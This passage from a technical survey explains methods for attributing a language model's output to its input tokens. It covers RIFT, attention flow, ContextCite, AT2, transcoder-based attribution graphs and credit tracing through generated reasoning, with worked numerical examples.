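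Some advantage for early tokens is therefore real, and a sum over paths can reproduce it if the residual stream has the right share. But for five of the models, the calculation predicted the profile from only the causal mask, the positional penalties and these average shares. It didn't use the words, so an accurate position profile can't identify which word mattered in a particular prompt.

### RIFT: one path per token

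RIFT, published in October 2026, avoids the sum. It treats each link as a resistor with a resistance of 1 divided by the link weight, finds the path of least resistance from each token to the output, and scores the token by that path alone. Let r(l, i) be the least resistance from the hidden state at layer l and position i to the output. The algorithm is:

1. Set r to 0 at the last position of the top layer and to infinity at every other position there.
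2. Move down one layer. For each position j, add the resistance of every link from j to a position i above it to r at that position, and keep the smallest total:

   r(l − 1, j) = minimum over i of [1 / w(j → i) + r(l, i)].

3. Repeat down to the embeddings. A token with a lower resistance ranks higher.

This is the usual backward recursion, except that it adds along a path instead of multiplying, and takes the minimum over paths instead of the sum. It visits every link once, so it takes about as much computation as rollout.

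To compare it with rollout, we can use the link weights from the three-token example. In the top layer, the links from h₁, h₂ and h₃ have resistances of 1/0.2 = 5, 1/0.3 = 3.33 and 1/0.5 = 2. One layer down, the options are:

| Token | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Through h₃ | Least resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 3.33 = 7.33 | 3.33 + 2 = 5.33 | 5.33 |
| x₂ | none | 1.33 + 3.33 = 4.67 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 4.67 |
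| x₃ | none | none | 1.67 + 2 = 3.67 | 3.67 |

The order is now x₃, x₂, x₁. Rollout and attention flow both put x₁ first because it has three moderate paths, but RIFT ignores two of them. The resistor analogy also fails here, since current in a real circuit uses every route. Adding the conductances (1 over resistance) of each token's routes gives 0.49 for x₁, 0.30 for x₂ and 0.27 for x₃, so x₁ again comes first.

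Resistance also penalizes weak links more than a product does. A path with weights of 0.9 and 0.25 has a larger product than one with weights of 0.45 and 0.45 (0.225 against 0.203), but its resistance is also higher (5.1 against 4.4) because of the 0.25 link.

Taking the minimum reduces the advantage of early tokens but doesn't remove it. In the uniform example with ten layers and a half share for the residual stream, rollout gives the first token 52 times the score of the third. Their least resistances are both 15, and the second token's is 18. With 32 layers, the first token's resistance is 37 and the third's is 48, because staying at the first position adds less resistance per layer. But resistance grows linearly with the number of layers, whereas the ratio between rollout scores grows exponentially.

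### Testing RIFT against token replacements

The evaluation of RIFT used 576 prompts held out from the method's development and four models with at most 4 billion parameters each. To get labels, the experimenters replaced one token with another and measured the effect. RIFT's scores correlated with these effects at 0.52 to 0.68.

These figures need a point of comparison, because a token's measured effect depends on what replaces it. Changing "Needle" to "Tower" may affect the answer much less than changing it to "banana", and no single score for "Needle" can match both effects. The evaluation therefore also measured how well the effects of two different replacements agreed. That agreement indicates how much of the measured effect is due to the original token rather than its replacement, but it isn't a strict upper limit on how well a score can correlate with the measured effects. If two sets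 of effects correlate at 0.64 and their differences are independent noise, a score that captured everything they share would correlate with each at about 0.8.

Attention flow did badly. In 383 of 384 prompts on Qwen3, it ordered the tokens by position. The case where every link has the same capacity c suggests why. A token with k positions from its own to the end can then send a flow of k × c, because it can use one path through each of those positions. The first of 300 tokens gets 300c and the last gets c. Metzger and colleagues had noticed that flow in a decoder depends on position, and they proposed a normalisation intended to give every token the same flow when every link has equal capacity.

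RIFT was tested against attention-based methods and a gradient baseline, but only on prompts of up to 307 tokens with single-token answers. In a 100,000-token document, attention can spread over many more positions, so individual links may become too weak for one path to stand out. In a long answer, the prompt can also act through tokens the model has already written.

### Why one path can predict better than the sum

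RIFT's success is puzzling. In a linear network, a token's exact influence is the sum over all its paths, so discarding all but one path should make the scores worse.

One likely reason is that the exact sum has signs and directions, which attention weights lack. Suppose one token has a single path that contributes 1, while another has 10,000 paths that each contribute 0.001 or −0.001 at random. The second token's contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.1 in size. Adding their absolute values instead gives 10, which ranks the second token far above the first. Keeping only each token's strongest path gives 1 and 0.001, which understates the second token's total but ranks the two correctly.

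The labels may also favour RIFT. When the first token is replaced, the new token can still serve as an attention sink, so the measured effect excludes any influence that the first position would have with either token. Rollout and attention flow assign much of their credit to this kind of influence. Deleting the token or moving the whole prompt instead might make them look better.

A third possibility is that rollout's sum fails because it gives the residual stream a fixed half share, which Herasimchyk and colleagues found to be far from the measured values. To separate these explanations, one could run the sum and the single path with the same measured link weights and compare both with the same token replacements. If the sum then did as well as the single path, rollout's weights would be at fault. If it didn't, the missing signs would be the more likely cause.

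Scoring a token by a single path must still underestimate its influence when it acts through many paths that reinforce one another. A token with ten paths that each contribute 0.1 has as much influence as a token with one path that contributes 1, but RIFT would rank the first much lower. RIFT's correlations suggest that such cases didn't dominate these short prompts.

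## Weights fitted to data: AT2 and attribution graphs

Rollout, attention flow and RIFT use attention weights as they are and treat all heads in a layer alike. AT2 and attribution graphs instead use weights fitted to data. AT2 learns a coefficient for every attention head so that attention, weighted by these coefficients, predicts how the output changes when part of the prompt is missing. Attribution graphs replace the MLP blocks with trained substitutes and trace influence through those.

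### A regression for every answer

AT2's starting point is a method that fits a new set of scores for each answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the text supplied with a question into sources, usually sentences. They remove a random subset of the sources, keeping each with a probability of one half, and compute the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. After 32 to 256 such runs, they fit

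log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight wᵢ is the source's influence score. The left side is the log-odds, which suits a linear fit better than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and one from 0.59 to 0.50 are the same size as probabilities, but in log-odds they are 2.40 and 0.36.

A text with 98 sentences has 98 unknown weights, so 32 runs would normally be too few to estimate them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

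Random subsets also reveal redundancy, which removing one source at a time can miss. Suppose two sentences act like the OR gate described earlier, so the output is 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. Across all four subsets, the average output is 1 when a given sentence is present and 0.5 when it is missing, so an unpenalised regression gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. An AND gate produces the same weights. The regression therefore identifies the important sentences in both cases, but its weights don't distinguish OR from AND.

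Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores on two models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources. They also added up the scores of the sources present in random subsets and computed the rank correlation of these sums with the answer's actual probabilities. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out effects, gradients, average attention and text similarity. Average attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. The second test favours ContextCite somewhat, since it uses the same kind of random removal as the regression.

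### One coefficient per attention head

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) moves most of that work into a training phase. Its method, AT2, scores a source s as

score(s) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(s),

where the sum runs over all attention heads, aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s while the model produces the answer, and θₕ is the head's learned coefficient. GPT-2 small would need 144 coefficients. The training data are removals like those in ContextCite, and the coefficients should make the summed scores of the remaining sources track the measured probability of the answer. They then stay fixed, so a new prompt needs no removals at all.

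If all the coefficients are equal, AT2 reduces to average attention. A small example shows what the fit can correct. Head A copies useful text, while head B attends to a sentence that it barely copies from:

| | Attention from A | Attention from B | Average attention | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| Source 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Average attention ranks the sources in the wrong order. Coefficients of 5 for head A and 0 for head B reproduce both effects exactly. Over many prompts, no set of coefficients will fit perfectly, and a head gets the same coefficient whether it helps or hinders a particular answer. Even so, AT2 performs about as well as methods that need many removals per answer, and it uses much less computation.

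AT2 uses only attention from the positions where the model produces the answer. It has no backward recursion and ignores attention between positions in the prompt, so indirect effects can enter only through the coefficients. For example, in the name task, the heads that direct the name movers' attention attend from the last position to the second "John". If removing that "John" changes the answer in training prompts, the fit can give those heads a large coefficient even though they do not copy the answer.

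But no choice of coefficients can account for influence that doesn't appear in the attention from the answer. Suppose an early layer copies a fact from sentence 1 into a hidden state in sentence 2, and every later head gets the fact from there. Removing sentence 1 would ruin the answer, but sentence 1 still gets a score of zero because its aₕ is zero in every head. Scoring whole sentences avoids this problem when the copying stays within a sentence, as with "po" and "or" in the word-splitting experiment.

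### Replacing the MLP blocks

Attribution graphs follow indirect influence step by step. The MLP block is the difficult part, because gradients, LRP and LTP all need a rule for dividing credit there. A transcoder avoids having to choose a rule by replacing the block with a wider layer, trained to give the same output from the same input with only a few units active. These units are called features, and researchers hope each will respond to one recognisable concept, which single neurons often don't.

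A feature has an encoder vector e, which it compares with the hidden state, and a decoder vector d, which it writes to the residual stream. Its activation a is e · x if that exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. At a single position, a feature s in a lower layer therefore contributes

a(s) · (d(s) · e(t))

to the input of a feature t in a higher layer. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, only the first factor depends on the prompt, while the second is a fixed connection between the two features.

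For features at different positions, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) holds the attention weights fixed and carries e(t) back through a head's value and output matrices. This gives a vector at the position the head read from, and the dot product of that vector with anything written there is a contribution to t. LTP carries its target vector back the same way if all the weight is on the value route.

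*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared error in every layer's MLP output plus a penalty on active features. The transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7% respectively.

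Replacing all the MLP blocks at once lets errors build up. On a set of prompts that excluded very confident predictions, the largest replacement model's top token matched the research model's only half the time. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of each MLP output as a constant, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but the agreement is built in, so it doesn't show that the two models compute the output in the same way.

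### A graph with four nodes

The nodes of an attribution graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The link from node s to node t has the strength

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t),

where w adds up all routes through the residual stream and frozen attention heads that do not pass through another feature. The links into a feature add up to its input.

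A small attribution graph might have one embedding, one error node, one feature and one logit. The feature receives 3 from the embedding and −1 from the error node, so its activation is 2. With a weight of w = 1.5, the feature contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit. The embedding contributes another 1 directly, so the logit is 4.

One way to score a node is to take the usual sum over paths, with w as the link weights, and multiply it by the activation of the node where the paths start. Since w is a derivative and an active feature passes on its input unchanged, this score is gradient times input in the frozen model. The embedding's score is 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.5 and the error node's is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5, for a total of 4.

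Ameisen and colleagues use a different measure to rank nodes. They take the absolute value of each link, or set negative links to zero, and then divide the links into each node by their total. With absolute values, the normalised links are:

| Link into | From the embedding | From the error node | From the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 | none |
| Logit | 1/4 = 0.25 | none | 3/4 = 0.75 |

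Let A now be the matrix of these numbers, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, and so on. The total over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In this graph, A² has two entries, both in the logit's row: 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for the embedding and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for the error node. No path has three steps, so A³ is zero. The logit's row of B then gives the influence of each node, which we can compare with the effect of removing it from the local replacement model:

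| | Embedding | Error node | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence in B | 0.8125 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 5.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Fall in the logit after removal | 4 | −1.5 | 3 |

Every path starts at the embedding or the error node, so these two account for all the influence. The feature's 0.75 lies on the same paths and should not be added to their scores. B also gives the error node a positive score, although its effect on the answer is negative. Gradient times input keeps the sign but overstates the embedding's effect, because without the embedding the feature's input is −1 and the feature switches off. The features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model.

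Computing all the links takes one backward pass for each feature and output node in the graph, or about a thousand passes for ten tokens with a hundred active features each. If gradient times input were enough, a single pass would give the token scores, but normalising the links requires all the passes.

### Error nodes and pruning

An error node has no incoming links, so any influence that reaches it stops there, even though the missing part of the MLP output must also depend on the tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence that gets back to the embeddings, and it is 0.8125 in the four-node graph. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for ordinary ones, which work on a single layer. With ordinary transcoders, almost two thirds of the influence is therefore not traced to any token.

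Cross-layer features score higher partly because their paths are shorter, and influence can be lost to an error node at each step. On another prompt, the average path from an embedding to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. But the shorter paths can misrepresent the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into a few in the first layer, which hid this interaction.

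The errors are worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show which words had caused the refusal.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, different node thresholds gave:

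| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes, counting pruned nodes as errors. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers completeness by 0.17.

Pruning selects only among active features, so the graph also omits influence that works by keeping features inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a prompt mentions Michael Jordan, the features for declining are inactive and don't appear in the graph, so their suppression isn't attributed to the name. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

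### Checking the routes with interventions

Since the replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph showed one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 of "36" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the routes are separate, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9. Reversing the features for the 9 of "59" changed the answer to 91, whose last digit has no similar explanation.

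In a broader comparison of influence scores with measured effects, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. Influence over all paths also predicted effects on the output better than direct links did, which is evidence that the recursion is useful.

Predictions of the exact changes were less reliable. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement model and in the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The mismatch grew considerably in later layers, particularly in the size of the changes. The case studies are also a lenient test because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the strongest effect. They also kept attention weights at their original values, so these experiments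 could not reveal influence through changes in attention, which the graph omits.

### Influence that changes attention

That omission can remove the most interesting part of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this omission made the graph essentially useless.

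Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's score is a product of the hidden state at the reading position (the query side) and the one at the position it reads (the key side). If each hidden state is a sum of feature vectors u with activations a and b, then

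score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors,

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each pair gets one term. A hundred active features on each side make 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions, so in practice a researcher looks at the largest.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

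Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow, and a second version asked whether it is red. In both versions, similar features at "banana" fed the features that decided between "Yes" and "No", but different heads carried the links. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did so when it didn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that only adds up the links would not show the comparison that decides the answer.

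The number of routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, which makes it hard to identify which head carries which link. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which split the hidden state itself into features after every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. However, links through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the reason for using transcoders. The pair terms also explain only an attention score, not the final attention weight, which depends on the scores at all the other positions too. They appear beside the links but are not included in the sum over paths, so a token that acts only by directing attention still has no influence score for that effect.

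One alternative is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention links until only 0.22% were active. Its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Explaining 90% of a graph link then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. But the sparse model may route information differently, so its graph isn't proof of how the original found the answer.

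The other option is to replace attention as well. *Low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, splits attention layers into many small units, with few active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered the circuit for repeating an earlier pattern. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B, in a release dated April 2026 in Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* listing. The resulting graphs include attention features as nodes. For each attention feature, the user can see which features on the query and key sides made it attend where it did, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

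Most graphs still leave this out. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for cross-layer transcoders, lists frozen attention among the library's limitations. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, also freezes attention and leaves the question of why the model attends where it does for future work.

### What the training buys

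AT2 and transcoders have different training targets, which largely determine what their scores mean. AT2 learns from the effect of removing text, which is also what a faithfulness test measures. Its scores succeed if they predict the effects of removals on new prompts, regardless of how the influence passed through the model. A transcoder learns to copy MLP outputs, and its training doesn't reward correct influence scores.

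Training on the final output as well does not solve this. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

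However, an attribution graph can show the intermediate steps between an input token and the output, which AT2 can't. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey and colleagues found two routes in Gemma 2 2B. One goes from Dallas through features for Texas to features for saying "Austin", and the other goes directly from Dallas to Austin. AT2 could give "Dallas" a high score, but the score wouldn't distinguish between the two routes.

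Sparse features can also change how a computation appears to work. Lindsey and colleagues note that other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition show tables of digit combinations instead. A transcoder can match the model's outputs closely and still break up such a geometric structure.

Training also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. Training a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with *CLT-Forge* took 17 hours on eight H100s, and the saved hidden states filled about 4 terabytes even after compression. Each model needs its own transcoder because the features are specific to that model.

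Researchers disagree about whether the routes require this training. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did better than the model's own neurons on their measures of interpretability, although they expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used raw neurons to repeat one of the case studies from the work on cross-layer transcoders and got similar results. Neurons are usually harder to interpret than trained features, but a graph that includes all of them reproduces the MLP outputs exactly and needs no error nodes. However, it again needs a rule for dividing credit at each neuron's nonlinearity.

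## Influence that passes through generated text

The methods described so far explain a single predicted token in terms of the text before it. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it has generated much of that text itself. A prompt token can then influence the answer by changing an intermediate sentence that the model later reads to produce the answer.

Suppose a user asks a model how many bottles Lena has left after she buys 3 crates of 12 and breaks 4. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 4 = 32", then the answer, 32, which it can produce by copying "32" from the second step. The numbers in the prompt determined those steps, but a backward pass from the answer may attribute it mostly to the "32" in the reasoning.

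### Where the backward pass stops

A model generates text by choosing a token from its predicted probabilities and appending it to its input. When the model later computes the answer, it looks up the embedding of "36" exactly as if the user had typed it. That computation doesn't connect the embedding to the earlier logits that produced "36", so the backward recursion ends at the embedding.

The prompt can reach the answer by three routes:

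- Heads at the answer read the hidden states at the prompt.
- Heads at the answer read hidden states at the reasoning, which already contain information from the prompt.
- The prompt changes which words the model writes, and the answer depends on those words.

A backward pass follows the first two routes but not the third. Blocking the first route is not enough to isolate the written reasoning. *CASE* (2026) masks the answer's attention to the instructions to make answers depend more on that reasoning. It proves that the answer then depends on the instructions only through the hidden states at the reasoning. But the model computed those states while it could still attend to the instructions, so they can carry information that the words don't express.

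A large share of the credit can stop at generated text. On prompts from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that 29% of the total absolute attribution went to text the model had already generated. The question received 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the attention sink at the start.

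### CAGE: a table of tokens

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents CAGE, a method that runs attribution separately for each generated token. CAGE builds a table with one row per generated token, showing how much each earlier token influenced it. The weights in each row are nonnegative and add up to 1. CAGE then passes each generated token's credit back to the tokens that influenced it, until only prompt tokens have credit.

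Take two prompt tokens, p₁ and p₂, two generated tokens, g₁ and g₂, and an answer y:

| Token being explained | p₁ | p₂ | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.70 | 0.30 | none | none |
| g₂ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | none |
| y | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The last row leaves 80% of the credit with generated tokens and puts p₂ well ahead of p₁. Passing the credit back starts with the latest generated token:

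1. g₂ has 0.6. It passes 0.12 to p₁, 0.12 to p₂ and 0.36 to g₁.
2. g₁ now has 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56. It passes 0.392 to p₁ and 0.168 to p₂.
3. The totals are 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.392 = 0.562 for p₁ and 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.168 = 0.438 for p₂.

The order has reversed because p₁ strongly influenced g₁, which in turn influenced both g₂ and the answer. This is the usual backward recursion with tokens in place of hidden states. If P holds the table's prompt columns and G its generated columns, with a zero column added for y, the scores for all the generated tokens are

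P + GP + G²P + … = (I − G)⁻¹ P,

much like the series for attribution graphs.

Inside a decoder, adding up all paths with positive weights favoured early tokens. That problem is smaller here because every generated token can attend to the entire prompt. If each row of the table were uniform, all prompt tokens would get the same score. The method that fills the table can still have its own position bias.

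Making each row add up to 1 discards the size of the effects. Suppose a model begins nearly every solution with "Let's", so that removing any prompt token lowers the log-probability of "Let's" by at most 0.01. After normalisation, these effects still add up to 1, so all the credit that reaches "Let's" goes back to the prompt and none goes to the model's habit of starting this way.

Non-negative weights also can't represent a reasoning step that makes the answer less likely. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that after a certain point in the reasoning, further steps had negligible or negative influence on the answer. This point came at step 5 of 6 on GSM8K (school maths problems), steps 9 to 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task, and steps 11 to 16 of 16 on a logic task. The models' hidden states continued to track the task after that point,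 so finding relevant information in a late step doesn't show that it affected the answer.

A further difficulty is that a change in a token's probability is not the same as a change in the token. Suppose the model can write one of two intermediate steps. Let q be the probability of the first step when a prompt token is present and q′ its probability when the token is missing. Let a and b be the probabilities of the answer after the first and second step. With everything else fixed, the prompt token's effect through the choice of step is

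(q − q′)(a − b).

With q = 0.99, q′ = 0.60, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the effect is 0.39 × 0.7 = 0.273 if the model samples from its probabilities. If it always takes the most probable step, it writes the first one in both cases, so the effect is zero. A table computed from the finished text would be the same for either way of generating it.

### FlashTrace: whole spans and a few hops

Filling CAGE's table requires a separate attribution for each generated token, so a 5,000-token solution needs 5,000 attributions. In February 2026, *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduced FlashTrace, which scores a whole span of output in one pass. This makes the computation grow in proportion to the number of tokens rather than the square of that number.

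When the backward recursion is linear, one pass can replace separate passes for each token in the span. If the pass starts with a score of 1 at every token in the span, each earlier token ends up with the sum of the scores it would have received from the separate passes. Unequal starting scores produce a weighted sum.

FlashTrace uses reweighting of this kind to continue through the reasoning. The first pass goes from the answer to all the earlier text. The credit that lands on the reasoning then determines how much each of its tokens counts in the next pass, which starts from the reasoning. Each such extra pass is a hop. Applied to the table above, hops would give:

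| Hops | p₁ | p₂ | Left with generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0 |

One hop returns more than half of the missing credit to the prompt, but a second hop is needed to put p₁ ahead. In FlashTrace's own experiments, a single hop already improved faithfulness. The experiments used RULER, which tests whether models can find information in long texts; MATH, a set of competition problems; and MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. FlashTrace was more faithful than the existing methods and over 130 times as fast, which reduces the time to explain long reasoning from hours to seconds.

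The number of hops needed depends on how much each step relies on earlier steps. If the answer and every generated token get a share r of their credit from earlier generated tokens, then k hops leave r^(k+1) of the answer's credit in the reasoning. At r = 0.29, the average in the Natural Questions experiment, one hop would leave about 8%. At r = 0.9, three hops would still leave 66%. A long calculation in which each line builds on the previous one is closer to the second case.

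*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) raises this objection for models that reason about images. Such a model may first describe part of an image and then draw several conclusions from the description. If credit is traced back only a few hops, most of it stays with the description and conclusions, and little reaches the image tokens. The paper's method, VTRACE, sums all direct and indirect paths, so credit can return to the image and the text prompt however many generated tokens lie in between. But each additional step multiplies the credit by another estimated weight. If the method consistently overstates the influence of one image region on the descriptions, following more paths will not correct the error.

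### Explaining the response as a whole

DeltaTrace, the two-run method of Liang and colleagues, avoids hops because it explains the whole response, including the reasoning. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

log P(response) = Σ log P(rₜ | prompt, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

In the bottle problem, the 12 in the prompt gets credit for making "3 × 12 = 36" likely, even if the final "32" comes directly from the second step. The scores can be positive or negative, and they can be summed to score a sentence or passage.

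However, the sum counts changes in the reasoning whether or not they affect the answer. An instruction to write in short sentences might raise the log-probability of 300 tokens by 0.1 each, for a total of 30. The token "12" might raise the log-probability of two tokens by 4 each, for a total of 8. The instruction then ranks higher, although the answer would be the same without it.

On Qwen3.5 9B, DeltaTrace did better than three-hop FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. These measures track the probability of the response as tokens are deleted from the prompt. DeltaTrace divides that same probability among the tokens, so the comparison somewhat favours it over a method that starts from the answer. The result is still good evidence that DeltaTrace identifies the prompt tokens that the whole response depends on.

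### Removing one reasoning step

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) measures the influence of reasoning steps by intervention. Its method, AttriCoT, which resembles ContextCite, removes units of text, records the log-probability of a chosen output, and fits a linear model to score the units. It requires access only to the model's probabilities, and the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of the alternatives.

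The approximation keeps the original wording of the later steps. If we remove "3 × 12 = 36" but leave "36 − 4 = 32" in place, the model can still copy the answer from the second step. The first step then gets almost no credit, even though the model might never have written the second step without it.

A made-up example shows how much this can miss. Suppose the first step raises the probability of a correct second step from 0.50 to 0.95. The final answer is correct with probability 0.98 after a correct second step and 0.05 after a wrong one, whether or not the first step is present.

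| | With step 1 | Without step 1 | Effect of step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 fixed and correct | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Model writes step 2 again | 0.934 | 0.515 | 0.419 |

The first row measures the direct effect of step 1, with the later text as the mediator, and the second row measures the total effect. A separate attribution with step 2 as the output would show how step 2 depends on step 1. A recursion like CAGE's could then combine the two links, but it would have the same problem with probabilities as before.

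Blocking only the answer's attention to a step would miss even more of the step's influence, because the hidden states at later steps would already contain information from that step, as they do in *CASE*'s experiment with instructions. Deleting the step from the text and recomputing the later hidden states removes this route, but not the step's effect on the wording of later steps.

Having the model regenerate the rest of the text after each removal captures that effect but takes a lot of computation. If the model samples, each removal requires many regenerated versions to estimate an average. The new reasoning may also have a different number of steps, which makes it unclear which of its sentences correspond to the original ones.

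### Should generated text count as an input?

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* argues that an explanation has to specify which tokens can receive credit, and it describes two such specifications, or contracts. Under the local contract, generated tokens can receive credit, and the scores explain the next token given everything before it. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, the generated text stays fixed and only prompt tokens get scores. The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading local scores as an account of which prompt tokens explain the output.

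The experiment with Natural Questions used both contracts. The experimenters excluded generated tokens by setting each one's baseline to its actual embedding, which makes its integrated gradients exactly zero. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a correlation of 0.63 with the local ranking. The two lists of top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average. The prompt scores changed because the gradient at a prompt token depends on whether the generated text is present. In a linear model, fixing the generated text would not change them.

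But fixing the generated text does not pass its credit to the prompt. In the earlier example, treating the table's weights as a linear model, the options are:

| | p₁ | p₂ | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens eligible | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Generated tokens fixed, prompt shares rescaled | 0.25 | 0.75 | none | none |
| Credit passed through to the prompt | 0.562 | 0.438 | none | none |

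The last two rows both score only the prompt tokens, but they rank them differently. The second row covers only influence that doesn't pass through the generated text, while the third also includes the prompt's influence on that text. A user who wants to know whether a supplied document led to an answer usually needs the third. In the bottle problem, holding the reasoning fixed could make the numbers in the prompt look almost irrelevant.

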